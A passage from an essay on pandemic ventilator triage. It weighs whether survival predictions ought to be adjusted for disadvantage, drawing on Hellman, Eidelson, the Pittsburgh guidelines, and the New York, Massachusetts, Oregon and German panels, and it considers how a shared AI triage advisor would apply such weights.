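The three options that change the kidney points are repairs if those points exaggerate the risk. If the points are accurate, dropping them gives unacknowledged extra priority to patients with kidney disease rather than to disadvantaged patients. A wealthy patient with kidney disease would move up, while a poor patient with healthy kidneys and damaged lungs would gain nothing. Of the six options, only the neighbourhood weight openly adjusts accurate predictions for disadvantage. We can't tell from the example whether James needs a repair or an adjustment, because it gives the men's scores but not their chances of survival.

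Schmidt and colleagues also describe a more radical rule, which would prioritize the people who have received least and exclude only those certain to die on the ventilator. In the 20-patient example, this rule would give all ten machines to the worse-off area. On average 6.2 people would live, all from the worse-off area, compared with 8.0 under ranking.

All this depends on the premise that the cause of a poor prognosis affects the strength of a patient's claim. A doctor could reasonably deny that, because James would have the same score, the same chance of survival and the same amount to lose if he were a white accountant with an inherited kidney disease.

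### The duty not to compound injustice

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has developed a detailed account of why the cause should matter. She argues that if an action would compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) takes this idea from a 1969 case in which a US appeals court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of the company's better-paid jobs. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) applies the idea to algorithms.

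On Hellman's definition, someone compounds an injustice when they take the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for what they do, and what they do makes the harm worse or more lasting. Her main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. Abused women are more likely to die during the policy, so an insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more because of what someone else did to her. Another example is Aliyah, who lacks job skills because the state underfunded her school. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills also compounds the injustice, but less directly, since the employer's reason is her lack of skills and not her schooling.

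A hospital that ranks patients by prognosis resembles Aliyah's employer. If years of poor care damaged James's kidneys and the hospital turns him away because of that damage, it rejects him for an effect of the injustice, and its decision turns a chronic illness into a fatal one. On this view, the accuracy of the hospital's data doesn't justify the decision. Hellman distinguishes data that injustice has made false from data that correctly record its effects on people, and points out that greater accuracy helps only with the false data.

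Hellman argues that although the insurer didn't abuse Amy, it still decides how to treat her and bears some responsibility for the harm it adds. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that didn't cause its patients' disadvantage. She separates this responsibility from the duty to compensate victims, which falls on those who caused an injustice or benefited from it. A hospital that closed the only clinic in James's district might have both duties. New Jersey's attorney general issued the state's rules, and a state government influences housing, schools and clinics far more than a hospital does, so "we did not cause this" is a weaker excuse for state officials than for a triage team.

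The duty can give way to other reasons. Hellman says that if someone's abusive partner was himself a victim of abuse, his history is a reason for patience but doesn't require anyone to stay with him. She accepts that in hiring and lending the duty may matter only at the margins, for people who fall just short of their competitors. A hospital that applied the duty this way might choose a disadvantaged patient with a 50% chance over one with 52%, but not over one with 80%.

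Hellman suggests that insurers can spread the cost of sparing Amy by charging all their customers a little more, with a law requiring competitors to do the same. Ventilator triage also differs from insurance because a hospital can't spread the loss of a ventilator among its patients. If it spares James the added harm by giving him the ventilator, John dies, and John didn't cause the injustice either. Schmidt and colleagues would answer that structural advantages helped make John healthier, but having benefited from unfair arrangements seems a weak reason to lose one's life. Someone can therefore accept Hellman's duty for insurers and reject it for triage.

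The hospital will also seldom know why a particular patient is ill. Hellman says good reason to suspect injustice is enough for the duty to apply, and that the duty is stronger the more likely the suspicion is to be true. This seems right for a policy that covers thousands of people, but it gives a triage team little to tell John's family.

Hellman's definition also implies that a lottery doesn't compound injustice, because a hospital that draws lots uses no fact about the patients as its reason. Schmidt and colleagues had argued that an unweighted lottery does compound it, since James starts from worse health than John. Alex James Miller Tate replied that the lottery instead violates health care providers' duty to prevent unjust health outcomes, and Schmidt and colleagues welcomed the distinction. It matters for designing an advisor because a duty not to compound injustice only limits the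 reasons a hospital may use, while a duty to prevent unjust outcomes can require it to give some patients extra help.

### Whether the cause of a poor prognosis matters

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson agrees with Hellman that ranking people by accurate predictions can be objectionable but disputes her explanation. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he argues that two other things make the insurer's treatment of Amy seem wrong. She is already badly off through no fault of her own, and most people think we should avoid making such people worse off, whether or not an injustice caused their situation. The insurer also seems to accept domestic violence as just another variable in its prices. Beyond these two concerns, Eidelson finds nothing wrong with using an effect of an injustice.

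Eidelson tests this with the example of a prison that uses a personality test to identify people who are unlikely to reoffend and releases them early. One prisoner does badly on the test because he was abused as a child. The trait that lowered his score would predict violence even in a world without child abuse, so the prison isn't making use of the abuse. Eidelson concludes that the prison owes him what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as responsible for their situation and as dangerous.

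James's kidney failure is like the prisoner's personality because it would make death more likely even in a perfectly just society, so on Eidelson's view a hospital that counts it isn't exploiting an injustice. An advisor that used a patient's postcode or lack of insurance to predict death would be much closer to Amy's insurer, because those facts predict death largely through unequal conditions. Including the Area Deprivation Index among the predictors could lower the priority of people from poor areas, whereas Pittsburgh uses the index to raise it.

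Eidelson's reply doesn't rule out extra priority but, like luck egalitarianism, gives no reason to favour victims of injustice over people who are equally badly off through bad luck. *Frailty Triage* reports a similar complaint from the philosopher John Harris, that people are "doubly disadvantaged" when poor health lowers their priority for treatment. But any patient with a poor prognosis could make this complaint, including a rich one, so accepting it in full would mean ignoring prognosis when setting priorities.

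Hellman kept to her view in a published reply and suggested that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions. They disagree about whether basing a decision on an effect of an injustice implicates the decision-maker in that injustice when the effect would matter whatever its cause. People who judge an action mainly by its reasons will side with Eidelson, and those who look at what it does to the victim will find Hellman more convincing.

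Eidelson gives a different reason to depart from accurate rankings. He argues that inequality does extra damage when it follows visible lines such as race. It feeds stereotypes and concentrates losses in the same neighbourhoods and social networks, so each person's bad luck also hurts the people around them. Choosing the best candidates would preserve that pattern even if every prediction were correct.

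He developed this argument for jobs, loans and similar opportunities, and it applies only partly to ventilators. A parent's death can set back a whole family, and a neighbourhood that loses many parents is worse off still. But a ventilator isn't a step towards a career, and one hospital's choices barely affect the national pattern. The argument also supports giving weight to every member of a group, even those who have suffered little themselves, so a hospital couldn't use it to answer a patient who asks why a richer person went first.

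### Saving lives with a correction

Douglas White and Bernard Lo, the doctors behind the Pittsburgh guidelines, reject both a lottery and a rule that aims only to save the most lives. They keep survival as a main criterion but leave out long-term life expectancy. They give higher priority to patients from deprived neighbourhoods, by taking a point off their scores, and to workers in essential, high-risk jobs. They also refuse to exclude whole categories of patients.

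Defenders of the correction argue that ranking by survival alone would disproportionately deny treatment to poor patients and patients of colour. The University of Pittsburgh guidelines are based on a view of public health as aiming both to improve health overall and to look after the people with the least. White, Lo and Peek, in *Is considering social determinants of health ethically permissible for fair allocation*, likewise argue that triage by prognosis alone only seems equitable and would worsen existing disparities.

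The argument for adjusting predictions depends on the premise that a hospital in a pandemic is responsible for how health is shared across a population. A public health officer will probably find that obvious. An intensive care doctor could reasonably answer that a hospital is responsible for the patients who come to it, and that society should deal with the wider distribution by other means.

Even with equal prognoses, disadvantaged people would die at a higher rate, because they were also more likely to catch the virus. Suppose two areas have the same population, but 50 people from the better-off area and 100 from the worse-off area need a ventilator. Each has an 80% chance of survival with a machine and no chance without one, and the hospital has 75 machines. If it draws lots, on average 30 people from the better-off area die and 60 from the worse-off area. To bring the deaths to 45 in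 each area, the hospital would have to treat about 69% of patients from the worse-off area and only one in eight from the better-off area, which few people would accept. White and Lo want only to narrow the gap, and any acceptable correction could close just a small part of it, because most of it arises before anyone reaches hospital.

The debate has continued since the pandemic. In *Equity and ethnicity in the ICU*, Fenton, Willing and colleagues (2026) say the pandemic exposed the limits of "save the most lives", and they consider reserving some intensive care places instead.

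### Address as a guide to disadvantage

Hick and Hanfling (2021), in *Social Factors and Critical Care Triage*, support sending extra help to deprived areas but oppose using the Area Deprivation Index to choose between patients, because deprived areas also have privileged residents at low risk. When a health department sends vaccines and tests to a deprived area, the whole community still benefits. But using the index in triage could give someone a ventilator because of their address, ahead of a person a few blocks away who is poorer and in worse health.

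In a reply published with Hick and Hanfling's letter, White and Lo argue that hospitals already accept this kind of error. If a hospital withholds treatment from 100 patients who each have a 75% chance of dying despite treatment, about 25 people die who would have lived, even when the predictions are perfectly calibrated. White and Lo see no good reason to allow such errors when predicting survival but not when identifying disadvantage.

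Their comparison shows that misclassifying some individuals isn't enough to rule out the deprivation point. But nobody can know beforehand which 25 patients would live, whereas a patient could tell the hospital whether she is poor. SOFA also uses measurements of the patient's own body, while the index describes her neighbourhood. Someone who wants to reduce inequality in deaths across a population can accept an index that is right on average, but anyone who thinks extra priority answers a wrong done to a particular patient, including anyone who relies on Hellman's duty, has good reason to reject it.

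Hick and Hanfling also object that ranking individuals by historical inequity has no precedent and could seriously wrong some of them. White and Lo answer that they are trying to address the effect of present-day inequality on who dies of COVID-19, not to make up for slavery, segregated medical care or discriminatory housing policy, which would take far larger remedies.

This spares them from having to establish who wronged whom, but past and present disadvantage are hard to separate. Pittsburgh's main reason for the correction is that disadvantaged patients have more chronic illness, which builds up over decades. Yet someone who spent 40 years in a deprived district and moved out last year would get no point, while someone who moved in last year would get one. If the correction is meant to address present conditions, this is defensible only to the extent that a patient's current address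 affects how ill they become. If it is meant to address damage to health, their past address would be a better guide.

### The case for neutral prediction

Adjusting accurate predictions for disadvantage leads to more deaths. A hospital that makes ten swaps like the one at the start of this section should expect three more patients to die. Some of the people who die will themselves be disadvantaged in ways that an index misses. The reason to count survival need not be utilitarian. The University of Pittsburgh guidelines justify it on the grounds that everyone has a claim to protection from early death, and a society that can't meet every claim should meet as many as it can.

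A neutral rule also respects patients equally in one sense. *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* argues that saving more lives requires only recognising that all patients' lives have equal value. Such a rule gives the survival of John, James and Martin equal weight.

White and Lo also invoke equal respect, but they take it to mean that society should reduce the extra burden of illness on disadvantaged people. In *Rationing and Disability*, Hellman and Nicholson (2020) criticize state standards that aim only to save as many lives as possible. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, they want hospitals to give disabled people additional consideration, because treating all lives equally isn't enough when some people start far behind. The argument from respect therefore depends on whether we consider only the moment of choice or also what came before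 it. A person whose chances were lowered by injustice can reasonably object that equal treatment should have started earlier.

Supporters of neutral rules also argue that adjusting for disadvantage could reduce trust. People may accept losing a ventilator to someone with a better chance of survival, but not to someone chosen because of their postcode. If they suspect that hospitals favour some groups, they could come to distrust the rest of medicine too. An editorial summarised by Indiana CTSI, a medical research partnership, argues for applying clinical criteria to each patient individually, without assumptions that favour or disfavour groups.

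The evidence on trust is mixed. Schmidt and colleagues cite qualitative research in Maryland in which 83% of participants from an affluent suburb accepted giving priority to those most likely to survive, compared with 33% in a poorer part of Baltimore. Studies of this kind are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the gap is large. A prognosis rule may be widely trusted only among people who expect to do well under it. The argument from trust depends on the premise that the public as a whole accepts prognosis as fair, and residents of poor districts could reasonably reject that premise.

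Clinical criteria and the deprivation index can both be checked. Different laboratories can verify the same blood test, an appeals committee can recalculate a SOFA score from the chart, and anyone can look up an address's deprivation index in a public online calculator in less than a minute. Such checks protect patients against favouritism, which can return quickly once staff start judging whose life has been hard. A stronger objection to the index than difficulty of checking is that it can be calculated correctly and still be wrong about the person. This won't trouble people who care more about predictable rules than about accurate compensation.

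The most persuasive argument for neutrality is that structural inequity is better addressed earlier, before patients need a ventilator. Hick and Hanfling want to reduce it by building trust and improving access to care, testing, vaccination and early treatment. These measures can prevent severe illness, so they can help one person without taking a ventilator from another. Mistakes also do less harm, because a vaccine dose that goes to a wealthy resident of a poor district still protects someone and slows the spread of disease, whereas a misdirected ventilator may lead to a death. *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation* (Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson, 2022), which examines whether the case for affirmative action in jobs and education carries over to medicine, also suggests that the ethics of allocating vaccines and ventilators may differ.

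White and Lo could accept nearly all of this and still defend their correction, because a hospital can support vaccination in the summer and correct its triage scores in the winter. To rule out the correction, Hick and Hanfling would also have to argue that earlier remedies make it unnecessary or that it does more harm than good. James could reasonably reject the first claim. He is in hospital because the earlier remedies never reached him, and a better clinic next year won't help him now.

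### One advisor in many hospitals

A software company that sells the same advisor to hundreds of hospitals decides for all of them whether to adjust predictions for disadvantage, instead of each hospital deciding for itself. Something similar happened with paper rules in 2020, when several hundred American hospitals and several states adopted Pittsburgh's model guidelines.

White and Lo revised the model to reduce inequity, but Schmidt and colleagues found that the guidelines' website still offered the April 2020 version until June 2021. New Jersey had still not revised its version when they wrote later that year. In *Promoting equity with a multi-principle framework to allocate scarce ICU resources*, White and Lo objected to Schmidt and colleagues' account of the New Jersey rules. According to Schmidt and colleagues, White and Lo said the framework had four criteria, including priority for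 essential workers and younger people, and would probably reduce disparities. Schmidt and colleagues replied that New Jersey's text mentioned those two criteria only as "other scoring considerations" and gave them no points.

Software makes this kind of ambiguity more dangerous, because a program applies the points but not the intentions described in the accompanying text. Software could also solve the problem of old versions, since a company can update every hospital overnight, but a mistake in an update would spread just as quickly. Schmidt and colleagues suggest notifying everyone who downloads a guideline about major changes, or having hospitals register every version with the federal health department. For software, a public log of the rule, the weight and the date of each change would serve the same purpose.

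Some arguments for adjustment are stronger when many hospitals use the same software. When hospitals used different rules, a patient with low priority in one might have had higher priority in another. With shared software, the same patients get low priority everywhere. Hellman worries that wider use of data will compound more injustice than before, though she calls this a speculative claim about the facts. Scale strengthens Eidelson's argument even more, because hundreds of hospitals can affect a national pattern that one hospital can't. Neither point will persuade someone who thinks a hospital's duty is to the two patients in front of it, whatever happens elsewhere.

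Wide use also makes a mistaken adjustment more harmful. If the weight is too high, people die unnecessarily in every hospital that uses it, and no neighbouring hospital has a different rule to compare it with.

White and Lo defend the neighbourhood index because a triage team has no time to assess each patient's disadvantage, but that defence is weaker for software. A program connected to medical records could check a patient's own insurance, housing problems or missed treatment in seconds. That would partly answer Hick and Hanfling's complaint that a richer neighbour could go first. But poor patients often have thin records because they have had little care, so the program could miss the people who most need the adjustment. Patients might also stop telling their doctors about money or housing if the answers could affect their priority.

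Hick and Hanfling also argue that a triage team should not be told that a patient is Black, or drives elderly and disabled people to medical appointments, because such details can introduce bias. Software could address this concern by applying a published weight without showing the team which patients received it. The hospital should still keep a record that an appeals committee can open, so that families can contest the weight a patient received.

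A software company's authority to adjust for disadvantage is harder to establish. Hick and Hanfling argue that social factors aren't medical, so hospitals need community, legislative and legal support before they use them. White and Lo agree, and point out that community members in Pittsburgh and a diverse state task force supported their criteria. A software company has no comparable mandate, and approval in Pittsburgh doesn't carry over to Minnesota. This counts against a company quietly adding a weight for disadvantage or quietly setting every weight to 1, since, as Schmidt and colleagues argue, leaving the rules alone needs a justification too. The company should make the weight a visible setting with no default, so that a hospital or state has to choose a value and give its reasons.

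Even before the dispute is settled, developers can search for predictors that are as accurate as the usual ones but less closely tied to past injustice. Hellman recommends this and notes that developers must explicitly direct an algorithm to look for such predictors. Two survival models can be equally accurate overall and still place different patients near the cut-off. If one places fewer disadvantaged patients just below the cut-off and saves as many lives, a hospital can choose it without giving anyone's survival a lower weight, so supporters of neutral prediction have no reason to object.

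## Comparing the positions of ethics panels

Supporters and opponents of adjusting for disadvantage agree that a hospital needs public backing before it lets social factors affect triage. Several official and expert panels have considered the question on the public's behalf. In the United States, New York, Massachusetts, Oregon and the University of Pittsburgh wrote rules for ventilators or intensive care, and the National Academies wrote a framework for vaccines. They had much the same arguments to consider but reached different conclusions.

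### New York: survival only

The *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law come closest to neutral prediction. The Task Force, a state body of doctors, lawyers, clergy and ethicists, wrote them for an influenza pandemic. It estimated that a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would leave the state nearly 16,000 ventilators short at the peak.

Under these guidelines, a triage officer or committee that never meets the patients gives each one a colour. Red patients are likely to recover with a ventilator and unlikely to recover without one, so they go first. Yellow patients have uncertain prospects and get any ventilators left over. Blue patients have a high risk of death even with treatment, and green patients don't need a ventilator. Doctors reassess everyone on a ventilator after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who has not improved can lose it.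 If there are too many red patients, the hospital draws lots, except that children may go ahead of adults. The rule is closer to ranking by benefit than by prognosis, because the red category depends on a patient's chances without a ventilator as well as with one.

The Task Force called priority by chance of survival the most equitable method because it leaves out race, income, education and quality of life. It considered only whether patients would survive the acute illness, since longer forecasts could let in biased opinions about whose life is worth living. It rejected lotteries, first come, first served and priority for health workers as the main method because they were often subjective or did not help save the most lives.

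The Task Force was blunt about disadvantage: "Emergency planning must not serve as a means to resolve long-standing disparities". It accepted that access to health care was unequal but held that no allocation system for a crisis could resolve the resulting differences in health. That is true, but an allocation rule can still widen or narrow disparities. The Task Force also wrote that an ethical response must not make disparities in access worse, so it did consider the effect on them relevant.

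The Task Force did protect disadvantaged people in two cases. One concerns people who live on ventilators in nursing homes and other chronic care facilities, which had about 1,900 machines. The Task Force refused to add these machines to the common pool. Doing so might have saved more people, but none of the extra survivors would have been disabled. A chronic care patient who needs hospital treatment, however, is assessed like anyone else and could lose the ventilator, so some might have to choose between urgent care and keeping their machine.

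The other concerns how the state shares out ventilators among hospitals. The Task Force noted that hospitals in less affluent neighbourhoods usually serve far more people, and it wanted the state to send stockpiled machines where the population was largest relative to supply. So New York takes some account of disadvantage when allocating ventilators to hospitals, but not when hospitals choose which patients receive them. An AI that advises on distributing machines across a region could favour poor districts and still follow the Task Force's reasoning.

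### Massachusetts: a shrinking time horizon

Massachusetts issued three versions of its guidance in 2020, and each revision considered a shorter span of the patient's future. A committee of 16 people, mostly doctors and ethicists, wrote the version of 7 April. Under the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), the aim was to save the most years of life, and providers were to treat socioeconomic status, race, disability and homelessness as irrelevant.

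Advocates for disabled people, older people and communities of colour objected. According to WBZ NewsRadio's *Experts Optimistic Crisis Care Standards Won’t Be Activated*, on 20 April the state replaced life-years with the chance of surviving the next five years. The state reopened the guidance that summer with a larger working group, whose new members included the chair of the Governor's Black Advisory Commission and the head of a disability policy organisation. The public could comment on the draft from 6 to 12 October.

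The 20 October version dropped the forecast of survival over two to five years and stopped using age to break ties between adults, according to the Center for Public Representation's *CPR and Coalition Partners Secure Important Changes in Massachusetts' Crisis Standards* (2020). The Center, a disability rights group that had campaigned for the changes, was unhappy that triage teams would still predict who would die within a year, even though two doctors now had to agree. In *CPR and Coalition Continue Advocacy on Massachusetts Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), the Center had called survival to discharge the most accurate and least discriminatory way to set initial priorities. It was therefore asking for a rule close to New York's, which would change what triage teams predicted without giving any patient extra weight.

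*Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* examined written procedures from 32 states and found that 21 based access partly on how long a patient was expected to live after leaving hospital.

Massachusetts never added a weight for disadvantage. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's October text still forbids providers to consider socioeconomic status, but it adds that the criteria should "at all times minimize inequitable outcomes". These two instructions conflict if disadvantaged patients arrive sicker. The state could ease the conflict only indirectly, for example by forecasting over a shorter period or training triage teams to notice bias. The text also describes socioeconomic status as having no bearing on the likelihood of benefit, which is true only among patients with the same prognosis.

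### The Pittsburgh revision

The University of Pittsburgh's model policy changed its position more than any other. The first version gave lower priority to patients with a shorter life expectancy. The Massachusetts guidance of April 2020 and Pittsburgh's revision of April 2021 share a passage stating that they differ from other frameworks "in two important ways", one of which is that they refuse to exclude any category of patient. For the other, the Massachusetts guidance says that it tries to save the most life-years, whereas the revised Pittsburgh policy says that it refuses to consider long-term life expectancy.

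The revised policy gives a patient 1 to 4 points according to the predicted risk of dying in hospital:

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Risk of death below 25% | 1 |
| Risk of death 25–49% | 2 |
| Risk of death 50–75% | 3 |
| Risk of death above 75% | 4 |
| Death expected within a year from an end-stage illness | 4 more |
| Essential worker in a high-risk job | 1 fewer |
| Home in a neighbourhood scoring 8, 9 or 10 on the Area Deprivation Index | 1 fewer |

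Patients with the lowest totals go first. The university recommends LAPS2 or another severity score in place of SOFA.

This score adjusts for disadvantage through both neighbourhood and occupation. The panel wanted a broad definition of essential workers that included grocery clerks, farm workers, cleaners and bus drivers. It expected the deduction for these workers to narrow racial gaps, because the workers catching COVID-19 were disproportionately from minorities. A bus driver from a deprived neighbourhood with a 60% risk of death would score one point, the same as an office worker from a wealthy neighbourhood with a 20% risk.

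The panel supported the neighbourhood correction with the heavier burden of chronic illness and with evidence that risk scores overestimate deaths among Black patients. That evidence supports repairing the prediction, which the switch to LAPS2 already does in part, so the case for the neighbourhood point is stronger if it rests on chronic illness alone. The panel also considered correcting by race directly but cited major legal and political barriers.

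The policy also has safeguards that an AI advisor would need. A team outside the triage committee periodically reviews outcomes for unintended disparities by race, income and disability. Families can appeal a calculation error and have the score corrected, but they can't appeal the framework itself.

### Oregon: a committee without a consensus

Oregon put the question to a public committee, which could not agree. The Oregon Health Authority, the state health department, withdrew the state's 2018 rules in September 2020, after Disability Rights Oregon and others had filed a civil rights complaint about them. In January 2022 the state gave hospitals an interim tool for ranking patients by their chance of surviving to discharge, according to OPB's *Oregon announces long-awaited crisis care standards for hospitals as COVID-19 numbers rise* (2022).

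A 25-person committee reviewed the options from May 2022 to June 2023. Its members came from hospitals, public health, tribal communities, disability groups, and organisations for older people and immigrants. Harald Schmidt, whose argument about John, James and Martin supports extra priority, was one of its expert consultants. The health authority told members at the start that its goals included reducing health inequities, so it was not asking them to start from a neutral position.

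Sixteen members gave specific recommendations. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Resource Allocation Advisory Committee Final Report* (2023) gives these counts:

| Criterion | Members in favour | Members opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' estimate of survival | 14 | none reported |
| Priority for the most disadvantaged | 11 | 2 |
| Priority by occupation | 7 | 2, to one version of it |
| Priority for younger people | 3 | 6 |
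| SOFA or a modified SOFA | 2 | 7 |

Most respondents wanted both survival and disadvantage to count. But the 11 who favoured priority for disadvantage were fewer than half of the full committee. Nine of them wanted a weighted lottery called "equitable chances", and two preferred a points correction like Pittsburgh's.

Members in favour argued that combining the two criteria would remove a handicap that ranking by prognosis imposes on communities of colour. One of them wanted the hospital to consider a patient's own income, race or disability as well, because people from marginalised groups who live in gentrifying neighbourhoods would otherwise miss out. Opponents replied that deprivation indices describe populations and nobody has validated them for individuals. They also thought it unfair to expect doctors and nurses to undo society's prejudices while trying to save lives, and said starting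 at the bedside was too late. Both sides agreed that no approach is neutral and that even apparently objective medical data involve value judgements.

Because there was no consensus to adopt, the Oregon Health Authority wrote the rules itself. Its *Oregon Crisis Care Guidance draft* (2024) aimed to save lives and avoid worsening health inequities. The second goal is more modest than the one the authority had set for the committee, which was to reduce inequity.

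The draft dropped SOFA and told triage teams to place each patient in one of four groups by their chance of surviving in hospital with the resource: at least 90%, 50–89%, 11–49%, or lower. Patients in higher groups go first. If a group has more patients than machines, those already on a machine keep it and the others enter the weighted lottery. Their odds depend on the emergency's death rate among people from similarly deprived neighbourhoods. If the death rate in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods is three times that in the least deprived tenth, a patient from the most deprived tenth gets three times the chance of a patient from the least deprived.

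The health authority calls this a tiebreaker, but the survival groups are wide. In the example of 20 patients and 10 ventilators, patients with an 80% chance of survival and those with a 50% chance all fall into the second group, so everyone would tie and the lottery would determine who got each ventilator. But a patient with a 49% chance would not enter the lottery. One committee member had complained about an earlier proposal that put everyone between 11% and 89% in one group. The draft split that group at 50%, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

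Members of the public asked how hospitals would find the data in the middle of a disaster and how the lottery would treat people without a home. Several wanted a central system to do the calculations, and several worried that hospitals don't have to follow the guidance. The Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary* shows that the final guidance kept the lottery but changed the Area Deprivation Index from state to national rankings, since Oregon's hospitals also treat patients from other states. The state published answers to common questions about its *Oregon crisis care guidance* (2025) that March.

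### Germany: no ranking by the state

The German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament, said in a March 2020 recommendation that the state may not judge the value of a human life and therefore may not prescribe whose life doctors should save first. It said medical societies could draw up criteria within constitutional limits.

This argument rules out a state-imposed weight for disadvantage. It also makes it hard to justify a state order that hospitals rank patients by prognosis, since that too prescribes who goes first. On the Council's view, the same objection would apply to an AI advisor that used either rule on government orders, however accurate its predictions.

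### Vaccines and ventilators compared

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a framework for allocating COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. It used the Social Vulnerability Index, a US government ranking of census tracts by about 15 social factors. *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) describes the index as a tiebreaker between people with otherwise equal priority.

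| Panel | Aim | Outcome or risk used | Does disadvantage count between individuals? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2015 | Save the most lives | Survival of the acute illness | No | A crisis is not the time to settle old disparities |
| Massachusetts, April 2020 | Save the most life-years | Short- and long-term survival | No | Only biological factors linked to benefit should count |
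| German Ethics Council, 2020 | Protect every life equally | None set by the state | No | The state may not rank lives |
| Massachusetts, October 2020 | Benefit the population while considering equity | Survival to discharge, and death within a year | No | Same as in April, with inequitable outcomes kept to a minimum |
| National Academies, 2020 (vaccines) | Reduce harm from COVID-19 fairly | Risk from infection | Yes, as a tiebreaker | Vulnerable communities face more harm |
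| Pittsburgh, 2021 | Save lives and promote equitable access | Survival to discharge, and death within a year | Yes, one point off | Survival alone would turn away more poor patients and patients of colour |
| Oregon, 2025 | Save lives without worsening inequity | Survival in hospital, in four groups | Yes, in a weighted lottery | Emergencies kill more people in deprived areas |

Panels seem readier to count disadvantage for vaccines than for ventilators, but the evidence for a general pattern is limited. Massachusetts fits it, since its October guidance forbade providers to consider socioeconomic status in intensive care and a footnote excluded vaccines from the guidance. But the table has only one vaccine framework, and two of the four American bodies that wrote rules for ventilators also count disadvantage. Those two finished their rules after 2020, when the racial gap in COVID-19 deaths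 was well known, so the date may explain the difference between panels as much as the resource does.

The distinction between preventing illness with vaccines and rescuing people who are already ill with ventilators matters less than it appears to, although people often use it to defend treating the two resources differently. Suppose a city has 10,000 doses and two neighbourhoods of 10,000 people each. Without vaccination, 30 people would die in the deprived neighbourhood and 10 in the better-off one, and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths. The doses would save 27 lives in the deprived neighbourhood and 9 in the other. An advisor that maximised lives saved, with every weight set to 1, would send them all to the deprived neighbourhood.

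Disadvantage often raises the benefit of a vaccine, so a panel can favour poor areas without giving up any lives. It often lowers the chance of survival on a ventilator, so the same preference would save fewer lives. Whether equity conflicts with saving lives depends on whether disadvantage raises or lowers the benefit, which does not always match the distinction between prevention and rescue. A monitored hospital bed is a form of rescue, yet a poorer patient with heart disease may gain more from it than a healthier patient would. A vaccine that worked badly in people with chronic illness could create the conflict in prevention. The National Academies' framework is therefore weak evidence that experts would give up lives for equity.

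This also exposes a weakness in Oregon's lottery. The state sets the odds by how many people from deprived areas die in the emergency, which would be a good guide to who benefits most from a vaccine. But everyone in the ventilator lottery is already critically ill. A neighbourhood's death rate is higher partly because more people there caught the disease, so it doesn't show that a ventilator will do more for a patient who lives there. Oregon can defend its odds as a way to narrow the gap in deaths between areas, but not as a way to save more lives.

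Misjudging who is disadvantaged does more harm in triage than in vaccination, because someone who misses a dose can usually get one later. That is a reason to want better evidence about each patient and perhaps to give disadvantage less weight, but it doesn't show that disadvantage should get no weight.

Opponents in Oregon also argued that equity scores were designed for populations, not individuals. Sending vaccine to clinics in a poor district does differ from ranking two patients, but both kinds of decision arise for vaccines and ventilators alike. The National Academies' tiebreaker, as Mikell and colleagues describe it, ranks individuals by where they live. In New York, the Task Force considered the needs of poorer districts when it planned the distribution of ventilators among hospitals. Mikell and colleagues see no barrier to applying the method to triage, and suggest that hospitals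 use the Social Vulnerability Index or a reserve system.

### Who was consulted, and how their views differed

Most of the panels consulted the public, but on very different scales. New York ran 13 focus groups across the state in 2011. The Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Regarding Crisis Care Triage Options* (2023) reports that the state published its options in 12 languages and received 21 comments. People who comment on such documents have usually heard of them through an organisation, so their comments are useful for identifying objections but are a poor measure of public opinion.

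Research in Maryland shows how much the choice of participants matters. In a study published in 2014, Daugherty Biddison and colleagues asked community members which values should guide the allocation of life-saving resources in a disaster. Among suburban participants, 83% accepted giving priority to the people most likely to survive, compared with 33% of inner-city participants.

Pooling the two groups would hide the difference between them. If equal numbers took part from each place, 58% would accept ranking by survival. With three suburban participants for every one from the inner city, the figure would be about 70%, and with the proportions reversed it would be about 46%. A panel could truthfully report a majority for or against the rule, depending on whom it invited.

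The figures also don't show which rule the other inner-city participants preferred. Someone who opposes giving priority to the patients most likely to survive might prefer a lottery, a first-come, first-served rule, or extra help for the disadvantaged. The study therefore doesn't show that participants supported a deprivation index, although the University of Pittsburgh cites it as part of the public consultation behind its framework.

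Views on age differed as much as views on disadvantage. New York gives children priority in a tie because the Task Force found a strong public preference for saving them, and Pittsburgh favours the younger of two tied patients. In Oregon, several panel members found priority for the young offensive. They said many cultures don't value younger people above their elders, and that losing elders means losing traditions. Another member believed most Oregonians, including many older ones, would put children and grandchildren first.

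### Advice on AI in health

Bodies that write about AI in health usually endorse equity without choosing between correcting for disadvantage and predicting neutrally. One of the six principles in the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance is to ensure inclusiveness and equity. The organisation asks developers to make their tools usable by people of every income, age and ethnicity, and to avoid building in bias against marginalised groups. The US National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for AI also includes a commitment to equity.

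A developer could follow such principles by correcting a score that overestimates deaths among Black patients, and then rank everyone by predicted survival. Another could do so by adding Pittsburgh's neighbourhood point. Neither body gives a figure for how much expected survival a hospital should give up for a fairer distribution.

Oregon's guidance is more specific about what a machine might do. In 2024, the Oregon Health Authority suggested that a hospital could use a computer system to apply the lottery weights. The triage team would estimate each patient's chance of survival, then pause to check for consistency and bias before making the groups final. If a model produced the estimates instead, the hospital would need a similar check and would have to test the model's accuracy for each group before the emergency began.

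## Choosing the form and size of an adjustment

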